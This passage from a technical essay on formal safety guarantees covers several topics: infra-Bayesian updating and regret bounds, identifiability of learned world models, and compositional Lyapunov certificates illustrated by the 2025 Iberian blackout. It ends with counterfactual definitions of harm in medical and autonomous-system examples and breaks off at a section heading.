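Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon a good plan. The warning light from the earlier example shows the result of a fair coin toss, but it may be wired backwards. Suppose that after seeing the light, you can accept a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Planning to accept the bet whatever the light shows has an expected value of $1, however the light is wired.

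Now suppose the light shows heads, and you update each distribution by Bayes' rule. The coin is then certainly heads if the wiring is correct and certainly tails if it is reversed. The worst case is a loss of $10, so you refuse the bet. You would also refuse if the light showed tails, so you never take the bet, although the plan to take it was a good one.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping each distribution's original probabilities for the outcomes that are still possible, without scaling them up to add to 1. For each distribution, it also keeps the expected value the plan would have earned in the cases that did not occur. In the table, the light has shown heads, and the plan was to accept if it showed tails.

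| Wiring | Value of accepting now | Value from the case "light shows tails" | Total if you accept | Total if you refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ½ × $12 = $6 | ½ × (−$10) = −$5 | $1 | −$5 |
| Reversed | ½ × (−$10) = −$5 | ½ × $12 = $6 | $1 | $6 |

The worst total is $1 if you accept and −$5 if you refuse, so you accept, as planned. The drawback is that the agent has to remember what it would have done in situations that never arose, and its decisions depend on those situations. The rule matters for an agent that keeps revising its plans as it learns, but a verifier that assesses a complete policy in advance does not need it.

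### Regret bounds

Regret is the difference between the reward a learner could have had and the reward it gets. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it for hypotheses that are sets, and Appel and Kosoy, with ARIA among their funders, extend the theory. Let M be a hypothesis that is true of the world, and let f(a) be the worst expected reward of action a under M. Over T rounds:

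Regret = T × (the highest f(a) of any action) − (the learner's expected total reward)

The bound has to hold for every world consistent with M, including worlds that react to the learner's earlier actions. Theorists of adversarial learning usually compare the learner with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that comparison because in some problems of this kind, regret measured this way grows exponentially with episode length.

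In the setting that both papers cover, each hypothesis is a point in a space with Z dimensions. It imposes up to W linear conditions on the probabilities of the outcomes and leaves the rest open. One such condition might be that a certain outcome is twice as likely as another. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

- Kosoy: regret of at most Z² × (1/sine + 1) × R × √(WT)
- Appel and Kosoy: regret of at most Z × (1/sine + 1) × R × √(WT)

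"Sine" and R describe the geometry of the hypotheses, and this R is unrelated to the share of dangerous Predictors. The number of possible actions or outcomes does not appear in the regret bound. Regret grows with √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero and is ten times smaller after 100 times as many rounds. In the long run, the learner's average reward is at least what the true hypothesis guarantees, or the highest such guarantee if several hypotheses are true. So if the odd bits also follow a rule, and the class contains a hypothesis with that rule, the agent will learn to exploit that rule too.

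Appel and Kosoy also cover problems in which actions change the state of the world. Their model resembles the Markov decision process behind ACAS X, except that each action leads to a set of probability distributions over the next state. For episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, their bound on regret after T episodes is about H × √(S³AT). The best earlier bound was about H² × ∛(SAT²). The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with S. Ignoring constants, logarithms and one factor of H, which comes from a different assumption about the size of rewards, the new bound is lower only once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

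Bayes' rule requires the probability that a hypothesis gave to the data, but a hypothesis that is a set of distributions gives only a range. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the market's odds using the member of its set closest to those odds. The algorithm chooses the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. When the odds conflict with a true hypothesis, its bettor profits on average. Because that bettor's wealth can't exceed the fixed total, the conflict summed over all rounds is limited. With N hypotheses, this sum is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, which is about 12 for 1,000 hypotheses and 99 per cent confidence. An extra bettor, called the pessimist, profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

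The learner uses these odds to choose actions that either earn nearly the best guaranteed reward or help it to tell the hypotheses apart.

### Caution, cost and the remaining assumption

Worst-case reasoning may be too cautious. If the odd bits really are fair coin tosses, the agent gives up 10 cents in every odd round. It can avoid this loss only if it has a narrower hypothesis that is also true. The loss is acceptable if the odd rounds could bring a disaster, but it is a lot to give up if they couldn't. The modeller controls this trade-off by choosing the hypotheses.

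A more serious problem for safety is that regret measures lost reward, not harm. If each accident reduces reward by one unit and regret over T rounds is √T, a million rounds could include a thousand accidents. The bounds also assume that the same constraints hold in every round or episode, so they guarantee little about damage that cannot be undone. If an early mistake could destroy a plant, a true hypothesis would have to allow for a destroyed plant in every later round, whatever the agent does. The guaranteed reward would then be close to zero, so an agent that destroyed the plant in the first round would satisfy the regret bound.

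Learning can also take a lot of computation. Suppose the hypotheses correspond to all combinations of 100 yes-or-no features. The limit on the total conflict is only about 75, so the agent could learn from a manageable amount of data, but the prediction market would need a bettor for each of the 10³⁰ hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for problems with states is not computationally efficient and leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to √T. A fast algorithm exists for a similar game, but it requires the learner to see its opponent's moves. An agent in the physical world sees only the outcome, not the set of options from which nature chose.

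Finally, the true world must still belong to one of the sets. Suppose a faulty sensor flips one even bit in a million. Every rule is then false, and an agent that eliminates rules after one mistake will eventually discard the rule that correctly predicts all the other even bits. The modeller can cover the faulty sensor by widening the hypothesis so that each even bit follows the rule with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but this lowers the guaranteed value of a bet on an even bit from $1 to 98 cents. If the minimum probability is 50 per cent, the guaranteed value is zero. The set of all distributions always contains the true one, but it guarantees only the worst possible outcome.

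Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. It assumes only that the world satisfies one of its constraints, rather than that one hypothesis describes the world exactly. This makes it more expressive, because people often know constraints on a world that they cannot describe in full. Someone still has to find a constraint that is both true and strong enough to be useful.

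### Guarantees for learned neural world models

Neural networks can learn world models directly from images. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) show when such a model is accurate for one method, which trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers. The network is trained to give similar lists to two views of the same scene, such as neighbouring video frames. It is also trained to make the lists as a whole follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which stops it from giving every image the same list.

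The theorem assumes that a few independent hidden variables, such as positions and speeds, determine each image. If these variables are Gaussian and their values in the next view are a mixture of their old values and fresh Gaussian noise, the best possible network recovers them exactly, up to a rotation or reflection, because distorting a variable makes it harder to match between views. If a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between views, the corresponding quadratic function has a correlation of only 0.81 and the cubic one 0.73, so training favours a linear representation. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within a wider class of worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian variables have this guarantee. They checked the proofs in Lean, taking some standard background results as axioms.

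When training falls slightly short of the optimum, the error grows gradually. The assumption about the world matters more, and the researchers note that nobody can tell from the observations alone whether the hidden variables are Gaussian. They tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. With joint angles sampled from a Gaussian distribution, the network's output explained up to 95 per cent of the variation in the angles. With data from the arm's movements under a trained controller, it explained about 80 per cent of the variation in each angle at the best spacing between frames. With consecutive frames, it explained about 70 per cent for the first joint and none for the second. The physics and the camera were the same, but the controller's movements did not fit the theorem's assumptions.

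Klindt and colleagues prove that a plan made with the recovered variables is as good as one made with the true variables, provided that rotating the variables does not change the cost function. But many safety requirements do change under rotation. For example, "the first joint stays below 90 degrees" refers to one variable, so someone has to find that variable in the rotated representation, perhaps with labelled examples.

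The theorem covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions, which the network still has to learn. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) addresses this with a related method that identifies the hidden variables by predicting what happens after each action.

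## The electricity grid: joining models of different kinds

An AI system that balances an electricity grid has to predict several kinds of change at once. Voltage and frequency follow differential equations, while wind and cloud vary at random. Switches and safety relays act in sudden steps, and market rules influence which power stations run and when. Engineers have good mathematics for each of these, but a guarantee about the grid needs one model that covers them all, because a problem in one can spread to the others. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows which connections such a model has to include.

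### How the Iberian grid failed

The grid collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and about 55 million people lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E asked a panel of 49 experts to find the causes. Its press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), attributes the collapse to several interacting factors rather than a single fault. This blackout was the first in Europe in which excessive voltage drove the cascade.

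Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current.

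Suppose a busy line produces 60 units and absorbs 100. If operators connect an identical line beside it, each line carries half the current and absorbs 25 units. Together they produce 120 units and absorb 50, so a net absorption of 40 becomes a net production of 70, and the voltage rises.

In the half hour before the blackout, two oscillations passed through the grid. Bialek attributes one to faulty controls at a solar plant. The other was a well-known slow swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. The operators damped the oscillations successfully, but their measures raised the voltage, and so did the automatic protections that acted later:

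| Step | Purpose | Why it raised the voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Operators reconnect ten 400-kilovolt lines | Strengthen the network | Each line carries less current |
| Operators cut southern solar output and exports to France | Reduce flows between regions | Lines carry less current |
| Operators switch off some reactors | Support the voltage while it is low | Reactors absorb reactive power |
| Relays disconnect generators | Protect equipment from high voltage | The generators stop absorbing reactive power, and lines carry less current |
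| Relays disconnect customers | Stop the frequency from falling | The customers' machines stop absorbing reactive power, and lines carry less current |

At 12:32, the oscillations had died down and the main grid's voltage was below 420 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Spain's upper limit was 435. Then 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across five provinces a second after that. Each loss raised the voltage and led to further losses. By 12:33:21, Iberia had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

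A proof that the operators' measures would damp the oscillations could have been correct and still failed to reveal the danger if its model left out the voltage.

A voltage model would also have to include the rules for generators. Most wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When such a plant cut its output to follow a new schedule, it also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. ENTSO-E found that some plants changed output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to throwing a switch. In an early analysis, EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, noted a sudden step in frequency at 12:30 and suggested that the start of a new market interval might explain it, though a plant disconnection might too.

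The system also included people, since Spanish operators connected and disconnected reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest.

### Two stable parts and an unstable whole

A small example shows why proofs about the parts of a grid do not add up to a proof about the grid. Let x and y measure how far two parts are from their normal state, and let k be the strength with which each disturbs the other:

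```
x′ = −x + k·y
y′ = −y + k·x
```

If y stays at zero, x shrinks towards zero at rate 1, and the same is true of y if x stays at zero. Each part is therefore stable on its own.

Adding the two equations shows what happens when they are joined. The sum x + y changes at a rate of (k − 1) times its value. At k = 0.5, the sum halves about every 1.4 units of time and the difference x − y shrinks even faster, so every disturbance dies out. At k = 2, the sum doubles about every 0.7 units. The rising voltage and disconnecting generators in Spain formed a loop of this kind, though it grew in abrupt steps rather than smoothly.

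The proof that x is stable on its own is still valid at k = 2, but it assumes y is zero, and y is growing in the joined system.

### Lyapunov functions

Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a function of the system's state that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves roughly this way. A Lyapunov function is a proof certificate, and engineers can check it using the equations of motion without solving them.

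For x on its own, x² is a Lyapunov function because it changes at the rate 2x·x′ = −2x². Related functions prove other properties, such as that a system never leaves a safe region. Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) look for a common theory of all these functions.

A part of a grid also receives inputs, so its certificate has to allow for them. Suppose x′ = −x + k·a, where the input a can be anything. Then x² changes at the rate −2x² + 2k·x·a. Because (x − k·a)² is never negative, 2k·x·a is at most x² + k²a², which gives:

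rate of change of x² ≤ −x² + k²a²

The term k²a² allows for the input. If the input is small, x² falls until x is small too. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag called this property input-to-state stability.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

In 1985 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed a method, now known as assume-guarantee reasoning, for joining proofs about the parts of a system. For each part, one proves that if its inputs satisfy an assumption, its outputs satisfy a guarantee. One then checks that the guarantees of all the parts, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply each part's assumption.

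At k = 0.5, for example, we can prove that x and y both stay between −1 and 1 if they start strictly inside that range. The proof about x assumes that y stays within the range. If x reaches 1, it changes at a rate of at most −1 + 0.5, so it moves back inwards. The proof about y is the same with x and y swapped. Each proof can rely on the other's conclusion without circularity because both conclusions hold at the start and neither can be the first to fail.

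At k = 2, keeping x within 1 requires keeping y within 0.5, which requires keeping x within 0.25, and so on. No pair of limits above zero works, so the method correctly does not certify the joined system.

### Composing the certificates

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a general version of this method. For machines that move in steps, each part's next state must be safe if its current state is safe and its input meets the assumption. Its output must also meet the guarantee whenever its state is safe. The paper proves that if every part meets these conditions and the wiring passes its own check, the whole system meets them too.

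For differential equations, they replace these yes-or-no conditions with numbers. The Lyapunov function of the whole system is the sum of the parts' Lyapunov functions. The wiring's "slack" measures how much of the parts' decrease is needed to cover the inputs the parts send each other. The whole system is stable if some decrease is left over.

The only Lyapunov example in the paper is a series connection, where one system feeds the next. But the method also works on the loop between x and y. Let V = x² + y². The allowance for x's input is k²y² and the allowance for y's input is k²x², so together they come to k²V, which is the slack. Then:

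rate of change of V ≤ −V + k²V = −(1 − k²)V

| k | Slack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 V | V falls at a rate of at least 0.75 V, so the whole is stable |
| 2 | 4 V | No decrease is left, so the check fails |

At k = 0.5 the true rate is at least V, so the method loses a little precision but reaches the right verdict.

The connections need not be equally strong. Suppose y affects x with strength 2 and x affects y with strength 0.1. With V = x² + y², the allowance for x's input is 4y², which is too large. If we give y more weight by using V = x² + 20y², the allowance for x's input is still 4y², but that is a fifth of 20y². The allowance for y's input is 20 × 0.01 × x², a fifth of x². The slack is therefore 0.2 V, and the system is stable.

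In a series connection, a suitable weight always exists. In a loop, increasing the weight on y makes x's input easier to cover but y's input harder to cover. A weight that covers both exists only if the product of the two strengths is less than 1. This is a small-gain condition, a kind of requirement long known in control engineering, so the new theory agrees with an established result in this example.

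### Stable systems the method rejects

The rule works in one direction only. If the parts and the wiring pass, the whole is stable, but a stable whole may fail the check. Change one sign in the example at k = 2, so that y pushes x up while x pushes y down:

```
x′ = −x + 2y
y′ = −y − 2x
```

The cross terms now cancel, and x² + y² decreases at a rate equal to twice its value. The system oscillates and settles, but the allowances don't change because they depend only on the size of an input, not its direction. The slack is again 4V, so the check raises a false alarm.

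A part that is unstable on its own causes a worse problem, because its certificate would have to show that it settles down when its input is zero, and it doesn't. Controllers often exist to stabilise such parts. An engineer would then have to certify the controller and the unstable part together before using the pair as a building block. The same would apply if an AI system took the controller's place.

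Large networks raise a further difficulty, because Capucci and Myers add up slacks when they join diagrams. Five unconnected loops with k = 0.5 have a slack of 0.25 each, so the sum is 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1 even though nothing is wrong with any of the loops. For unconnected loops, one can safely use the largest slack instead of the sum. On a real grid, almost everything is connected, and someone has to work out which reductions of this kind are justified.

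The paper leaves practical software to future work. Its general construction covers safety conditions for machines that move in steps but not Lyapunov functions, so Capucci and Myers built that case separately. They hope to extend the method to requirements about whole histories, such as "after every fault, the voltage eventually returns to normal".

### A common theory of systems

Capucci and Myers build on a general account of how systems fit together, which Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, developed with funding from ARIA. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose. Libkind and Myers observe that nobody agrees on what a system is, and that nobody has to. They ask modellers to supply definitions of a few things and then require the definitions to fit together:

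- A system is whatever the modeller studies, such as a set of differential equations or a random process.
- An interface is the part of a system that others can see or affect. For x in the example, it consists of the input a and the value of x.
- A wiring, which Libkind and Myers call an interaction, describes how to connect interfaces. Applying it to systems produces a new system with an interface of its own.
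- A map between systems relates the states of one to the states of another in a way that respects how both change.

The theory covers three ways of connecting systems. The first sends outputs to inputs, as in the example. The second makes systems share variables. This suits electrical circuits, because two connected devices have the same voltage where they meet and neither voltage is the input. The third joins diagrams along the parts they have in common. This suits Petri nets, which show tokens moving between places and can represent changes such as people moving from "infected" to "recovered".

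Among other uses, a map lets us prove something about a system by proving it about a simpler one. The function that takes x and y to their sum is a map to a system with one variable, s, which changes at the rate (k − 1)·s. If we prove that s never exceeds 2 when it starts below 2 and k = 0.5, the same is true of x + y in the original system. Capucci and Myers have a general rule for carrying certificates back along maps this way. But a bound on the sum does not bound x and y separately, so a proof about a simplified grid model can limit the total without ruling out a local overvoltage.

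A behaviour can also be a map. A steady state is a map from a system that never changes, and a trajectory is a map from a clock, because it assigns a state to each clock reading. Libkind and Myers also treat Lyapunov functions as maps. Earlier theories of composition either had no maps or allowed them only between certain systems, such as those with identical interfaces.

### When the parts determine the whole

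With these definitions, "the behaviour of the whole comes from the behaviour of the parts" becomes a mathematical statement that one can prove or refute. It holds for trajectories in the example. Any trajectory for x and any trajectory for y form a trajectory of the whole if each part's input matches the other's output at every moment. Conversely, every trajectory of the whole splits into a trajectory for x and a trajectory for y that match in this way.

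The same is true of steady states. A steady state of x has x = k·a, and matching the wires gives x = k·y and y = k·x. The only solution is zero, both when k is 0.5 and when k is 2. The theorem is exact, but it does not distinguish the stable case from the unstable one, because it does not describe how the system behaves near the steady state.

For other kinds of behaviour, only one direction holds. Two devices that each copy the other's last value, starting from 0 and 1, swap values forever. Suppose we record only the repeating patterns in which the signals on a device's interface are constant. A device with a constant input settles at that value, so we record no swapping pattern for either device. The joined pair has no outside connections, so its swapping pattern counts. Combining the parts' patterns gives only the pair's steady states and misses the swap.

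The difficulty arises because the pattern we are looking for has a changing state that its interface hides. If we let the pattern show its state, as a clock does, each device can have a changing input, and both directions hold again. Libkind and Myers acknowledge that the parts' behaviours sometimes give only some of the behaviours of the whole, and suggest studying the difference. The missing behaviours are the ones that matter for safety, because a verifier that checked only the combined patterns could approve a grid whose regions swing against each other while its outside connections look steady.

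### Joining different kinds of model

In the kind of wiring Capucci and Myers use, all the parts must change in the same mathematical way. A modeller therefore can't wire a random weather process directly to a differential equation for voltage, and first has to translate both into the same kind of model, such as machines that take one random step per second.

Libkind and Myers treat such a translation as a map from one theory of systems to another, and one can ask whether it respects wiring. Euler's method does. It replaces x′ = −x + k·y with a step of length h:

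new x = x + h × (−x + k·y)

We get the same machine whether we translate x and y separately and then connect them, or connect them first and then translate the whole. Proving this for every possible wiring means we don't have to check it for each new model. But the translation can still be inaccurate, because Euler's method with large steps can turn a stable system into an unstable one.

When Capucci and Myers put two random systems side by side, they treat the systems' randomness as independent. But neighbouring wind farms share their weather, so they can fail together far more often than if they were independent, as the chemical plant's protective layers can. The modeller has to take the weather out of both models and connect them to a single weather process, much as Liell-Cock and Staton give a shared unknown a single name.

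### Compared with older tools

Engineers were joining models long before this theory existed. Hybrid automata can be used in proofs, as hybrid programs were for ACAS X, but the number of modes in an automaton multiplies with each added part, and a grid has thousands of parts that can be on or off.

Modelica, a modelling language for physical systems, handles shared variables well. When an engineer connects two electrical components, Modelica sets their voltages equal and makes their currents add up to zero. A compiler then combines all the equations into one large system and simulates it. The engineer can reuse the components in other models, but each simulation covers only one run and gives no guarantee about other runs.

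In co-simulation, each part keeps its own program, and the programs exchange values at fixed times. This helps when a wind turbine manufacturer does not want to reveal its equations. But in the simplest version, each program holds its inputs constant between exchanges, which can give false results. In the example with one sign changed, the real swings die out. If the programs exchange values once per unit of time, however, the simulated swings grow by about 32 per cent at each exchange, even if each program solves its own equations perfectly. The simulated swings die out only if the programs exchange values more often than about every half unit.

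So solving the parts exactly and then connecting them gives a different answer from connecting them and then solving the whole. With the double operadic theory, one can state this failure precisely and distinguish translations that respect wiring from those that don't. The theory also puts models, simplifications and certificates into one framework, so anyone who changes a part can see which checks to repeat. These are gains in expressiveness, mainly because they make results shorter to state and easier to reuse. They do not make any particular grid easier to stabilise or any Lyapunov function easier to find.

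In a comment on Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), Capucci similarly writes that much of the work combines things that already exist, and that the innovation is mostly in "doing all of it at once". He mentions balancing electricity grids as a possible use.

The published examples are still far from that. Libkind and Myers work out Petri nets and simple step-by-step machines in detail, but neither they nor Capucci and Myers certify a model of a grid. In November 2025, Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* described example applications as future work. Work in epidemiology is closer to practical use, but Baez's team builds its epidemic-modelling software on older methods of gluing diagrams together. Baez says these methods helped inspire the double operadic theory.

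### What a proof about the Iberian grid would have needed

An assume-guarantee proof for Spain might have had two main parts. The first would show that the grid keeps the voltage below 435 kilovolts, assuming that generators stay connected and absorb reactive power as required. The second would show that the generators stay connected, assuming that the voltage stays below 435 kilovolts.

The generators' guarantee was false. According to Bialek, plants began to disconnect because of overvoltage while the transmission grid's voltage was still below its limit. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the system's needs, and that some local networks behind the plants' connection points had poorly designed voltage control. A proof that relied on the official settings would not have applied to the real grid.

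Conventional power stations had a weak requirement too. They had to follow the operator's instructions on reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time, with no required response time and no financial penalty for failing. Some fell short of this. Even full compliance would not have been enough for a worst-case proof, which has to allow for the other 25 per cent falling at the worst moment. According to pv magazine, the operators also had no live measurement of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what they received, so they could not watch for the problem.

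Other gaps are in scientific knowledge. Nobody was recording what small generators did, so the causes of many of the disconnections remain unknown. Bialek (2026) writes that renewables are changing the behaviour of power systems in ways "we do not yet fully understand". The electronic inverters that connect wind and solar plants to the grid run software with many control loops, which sometimes interact and cause oscillations that engineers cannot yet explain well.

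Existing mathematics could describe much of what went wrong. Bialek says engineers expected the voltage to rise, and ENTSO-E considers the solutions it recommends already technically feasible. Better ways of joining models might have made it harder to approve a measure to reduce oscillations without checking its effect on the voltage, but only if the models of the parts had been accurate.

Changing the grid can also make the proof easier. Since the blackout, Spain's grid operator has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage, which Portugal already required. A plant that absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises weakens the feedback loop between voltage and disconnections. In the small example, this lowers k, which leaves more room for error in everything else.

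## Stating and checking "no more harm than doing nothing"

A voltage limit is an absolute requirement. Medicine has few of these, because some patients die whatever the doctor does. A more natural requirement for a program that recommends treatments is that it do no more harm than doing nothing would. ARIA's 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme gives an example of such a specification, which sets an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

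A verifier that requires safety under every distribution in a wide credal set may reject every policy, even doing nothing. If the specification instead requires no more harm than doing nothing, then doing nothing always passes, so the verifier never rejects every policy. But this requirement has two readings, and the usual logics for probabilistic systems can express only one of them directly.

### What probabilistic temporal logic can state

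Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G ("always"), which appeared in the thermostat example, and F ("eventually"). The formula G (overpressure → F vent open) means that whenever the pressure is too high, the vent eventually opens. A system satisfies the formula only if every possible run does, so a single run in which the pressure gets too high and the vent never opens is a violation, however improbable that run is.

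PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) attaches probabilities to such formulas. P≤0.2 [F dead] means that the probability that the patient eventually dies of the disease is at most 20 per cent. Formulas can also include deadlines. P≥0.99 [F≤10 open] means that the probability that the vent opens within ten steps is at least 99 per cent.

To check a formula like P≤0.2 [F dead], a computer solves linear equations. Suppose that each month, an ill patient on treatment recovers with a probability of 20 per cent, dies with a probability of 5 per cent, and otherwise stays ill. If d is the probability that an ill patient eventually dies, then

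d = 0.05 + 0.75 d

so d is 0.2 and the formula is true. Larger models have one equation for each state. If the untreated patient recovers or dies with a probability of 10 per cent each per month, the same method gives a death probability of 50 per cent.

On the first reading, "no more harm than doing nothing" means comparing these two numbers. The treatment passes because 20 is less than 50. This comparison requires only PCTL and a model of each course of action.

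### Two treatments with the same death rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give an example in which this comparison misses something. Half of all patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. The first treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The recovery rate is 80 per cent for both, but different patients die:

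| Without treatment | With treatment | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 50% | 40% |
| Dies | Lives | 30% | 40% |
| Dies | Dies | 20% | 10% |
| Lives | Dies | 0% | 10% |

The last row uses the second reading of "relative to doing nothing". Of all patients given the second treatment, 10 per cent are killed by it and would have lived without it, while the first treatment kills nobody. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer the first.

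PCTL cannot express this preference if the model contains only the probabilities of each outcome. Under either treatment, a patient has an 80 per cent chance of recovering and a 20 per cent chance of dying. The two treatments therefore have the same model, and any PCTL formula that is true of one is true of the other.

Richens and colleagues prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the action, its circumstances and its outcome. They construct two worlds that have the same outcome statistics but differ in which action does more harm. An agent with such an objective ranks the actions the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it can choose an action that does needless harm. Changing the penalty for deaths doesn't help, because the statistics are the same in both worlds.

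### Putting both outcomes in one model

To distinguish the treatments, a model has to describe what would happen to the same patient under each course of action. A structural causal model does this by making each variable a fixed function of its direct causes and a noise term. All the randomness comes from the noise terms, so one can change the action while keeping the noise the same.

Let L mean that the patient would live untreated, and let T mean that the treatment works. L has a probability of 50 per cent and is independent of T. With the first treatment, the patient lives if L or T is true. With the second, the patient lives only if T is true.

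Suppose a patient has died after the second treatment. Would she have lived without it? The calculation has three steps:

- Infer the noise from what happened. She died, so T was false. This reveals nothing about L, which still has a probability of 50 per cent.
- Change the action to "no treatment".
- Compute the outcome with the inferred noise. She would have lived if L was true, so the answer is 50 per cent.

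If she had died after the first treatment, L would have to be false, and the answer would be zero.

Richens and colleagues define the expected harm of an action as the average of

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the chosen action)

with the same noise in both terms. With a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying, and no treatment as the default, this gives 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. Taking the maximum with zero stops benefits to some patients from cancelling harm to others.

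PCTL can express the second reading if the modeller puts two copies of the patient into one model, one treated and one untreated, and connects both to the same noise terms. The requirement is then P≤0.05 [F (treated copy dies ∧ untreated copy recovers)], which the first treatment meets and the second does not. The limitation was in the earlier model, which described each course of action separately.

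A dedicated logic can make such requirements shorter to write. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) extends a form of PCTL with an operator for the probability that a formula would hold if we had made a certain change t steps ago. For example, after a robot hits an obstacle, the operator can express the probability that the robot would have avoided it if a different policy had taken over five steps earlier. When t is zero, the operator covers changes made now, and if there is also no change, it is the ordinary probability operator.

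### What trials cannot reveal

A randomised trial measures how many treated patients live and how many untreated patients live, but no patient is in both groups. The trial therefore gives the row and column totals of the patient table, but not the individual entries.

For both treatments, the trial would show that 20 per cent of patients die with treatment and 50 per cent survive without it. Patients killed by the treatment are those who would die with it but survive without it, so they make up at most 20 per cent of patients, and possibly none. The result is a credal set of joint distributions, with an upper probability of harm of 20 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, the trial cannot certify even the harmless treatment, and a larger trial would not help. Certification would require other evidence, such as biological knowledge that this treatment cannot kill anyone.

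Richens and colleagues recommend this upper bound when nobody knows the causal model. It works well when bad outcomes are rare. If only one treated patient in 1,000 dies, then at most one treated patient in 1,000 dies who would have lived without the treatment.

The alternative is to assume a particular link between the outcomes. Kazemi and Paoletti acknowledge that a Markov decision process does not determine its counterfactuals, and use a standard construction that selects one answer. In this construction, an outcome changes only if the new action raises the relative likelihood of some other outcome. Treatment raises the probability of living from 50 to 80 per cent, so the construction assumes that everyone who would live untreated also lives with treatment. It calculates a harm of zero from the second treatment's outcome probabilities, instead of 10 per cent. A verifier that used this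 construction would approve the treatment and report no error.

The same caution applies to Richens and colleagues' analysis of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In their model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. But the model assumes that the unexplained part of a patient's outcome would be the same at every dose, which no trial can confirm.

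### Doing nothing as a baseline

Comparing outcomes with those of doing nothing can also give the wrong verdict even when the causal model is known. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that bombs a camp it suspects of belonging to rebels. The camp actually holds refugees, whom the rebels were about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, so by this comparison the drone did no harm, yet most people would say it harmed them.

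Beckers and colleagues define harm by what actually caused the outcome. To test whether the bombing caused the deaths, we can hold other facts fixed. The rebels killed nobody, because the refugees were already dead. If we hold fixed that the rebels killed nobody and remove the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. The bombing counts as harm if the outcome is also worse than a default level of wellbeing, which the modeller has to choose and which need not be the result of any particular action.

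In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds' warning to take over, but the car will crash in eight. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely, so relative to that baseline the car helped him. Bob replies that it should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the car harmed Bob if the default is that he is unhurt. They call the harm strict only if the alternative would not have been worse for him. Whether the harm is strict therefore depends on whether "alert the driver" is an available action, so the two sides can at least identify what they disagree about.

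This definition is harder to compute. Deciding whether an event caused harm is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. Beckers and colleagues expect realistic models to be small enough to check every case. Richens and colleagues object that this rules out models with continuous quantities, such as their model of drug doses.

The baseline can also shift as a system makes one change after another. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

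| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance, 1/6 recover without side effects |

The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensive resistance, milder resistance, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A program that accepts a change when it helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients would then be worse off than with no treatment.

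Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can never produce such a cycle. Comparing averages is a version of the first reading, so it cannot distinguish between Richens and colleagues' two treatments. Keeping "no treatment" as the baseline for every later change also avoids the cycle, but after several years of changes it may be hard to say what would have happened without any of them.

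### Logics that compare several runs

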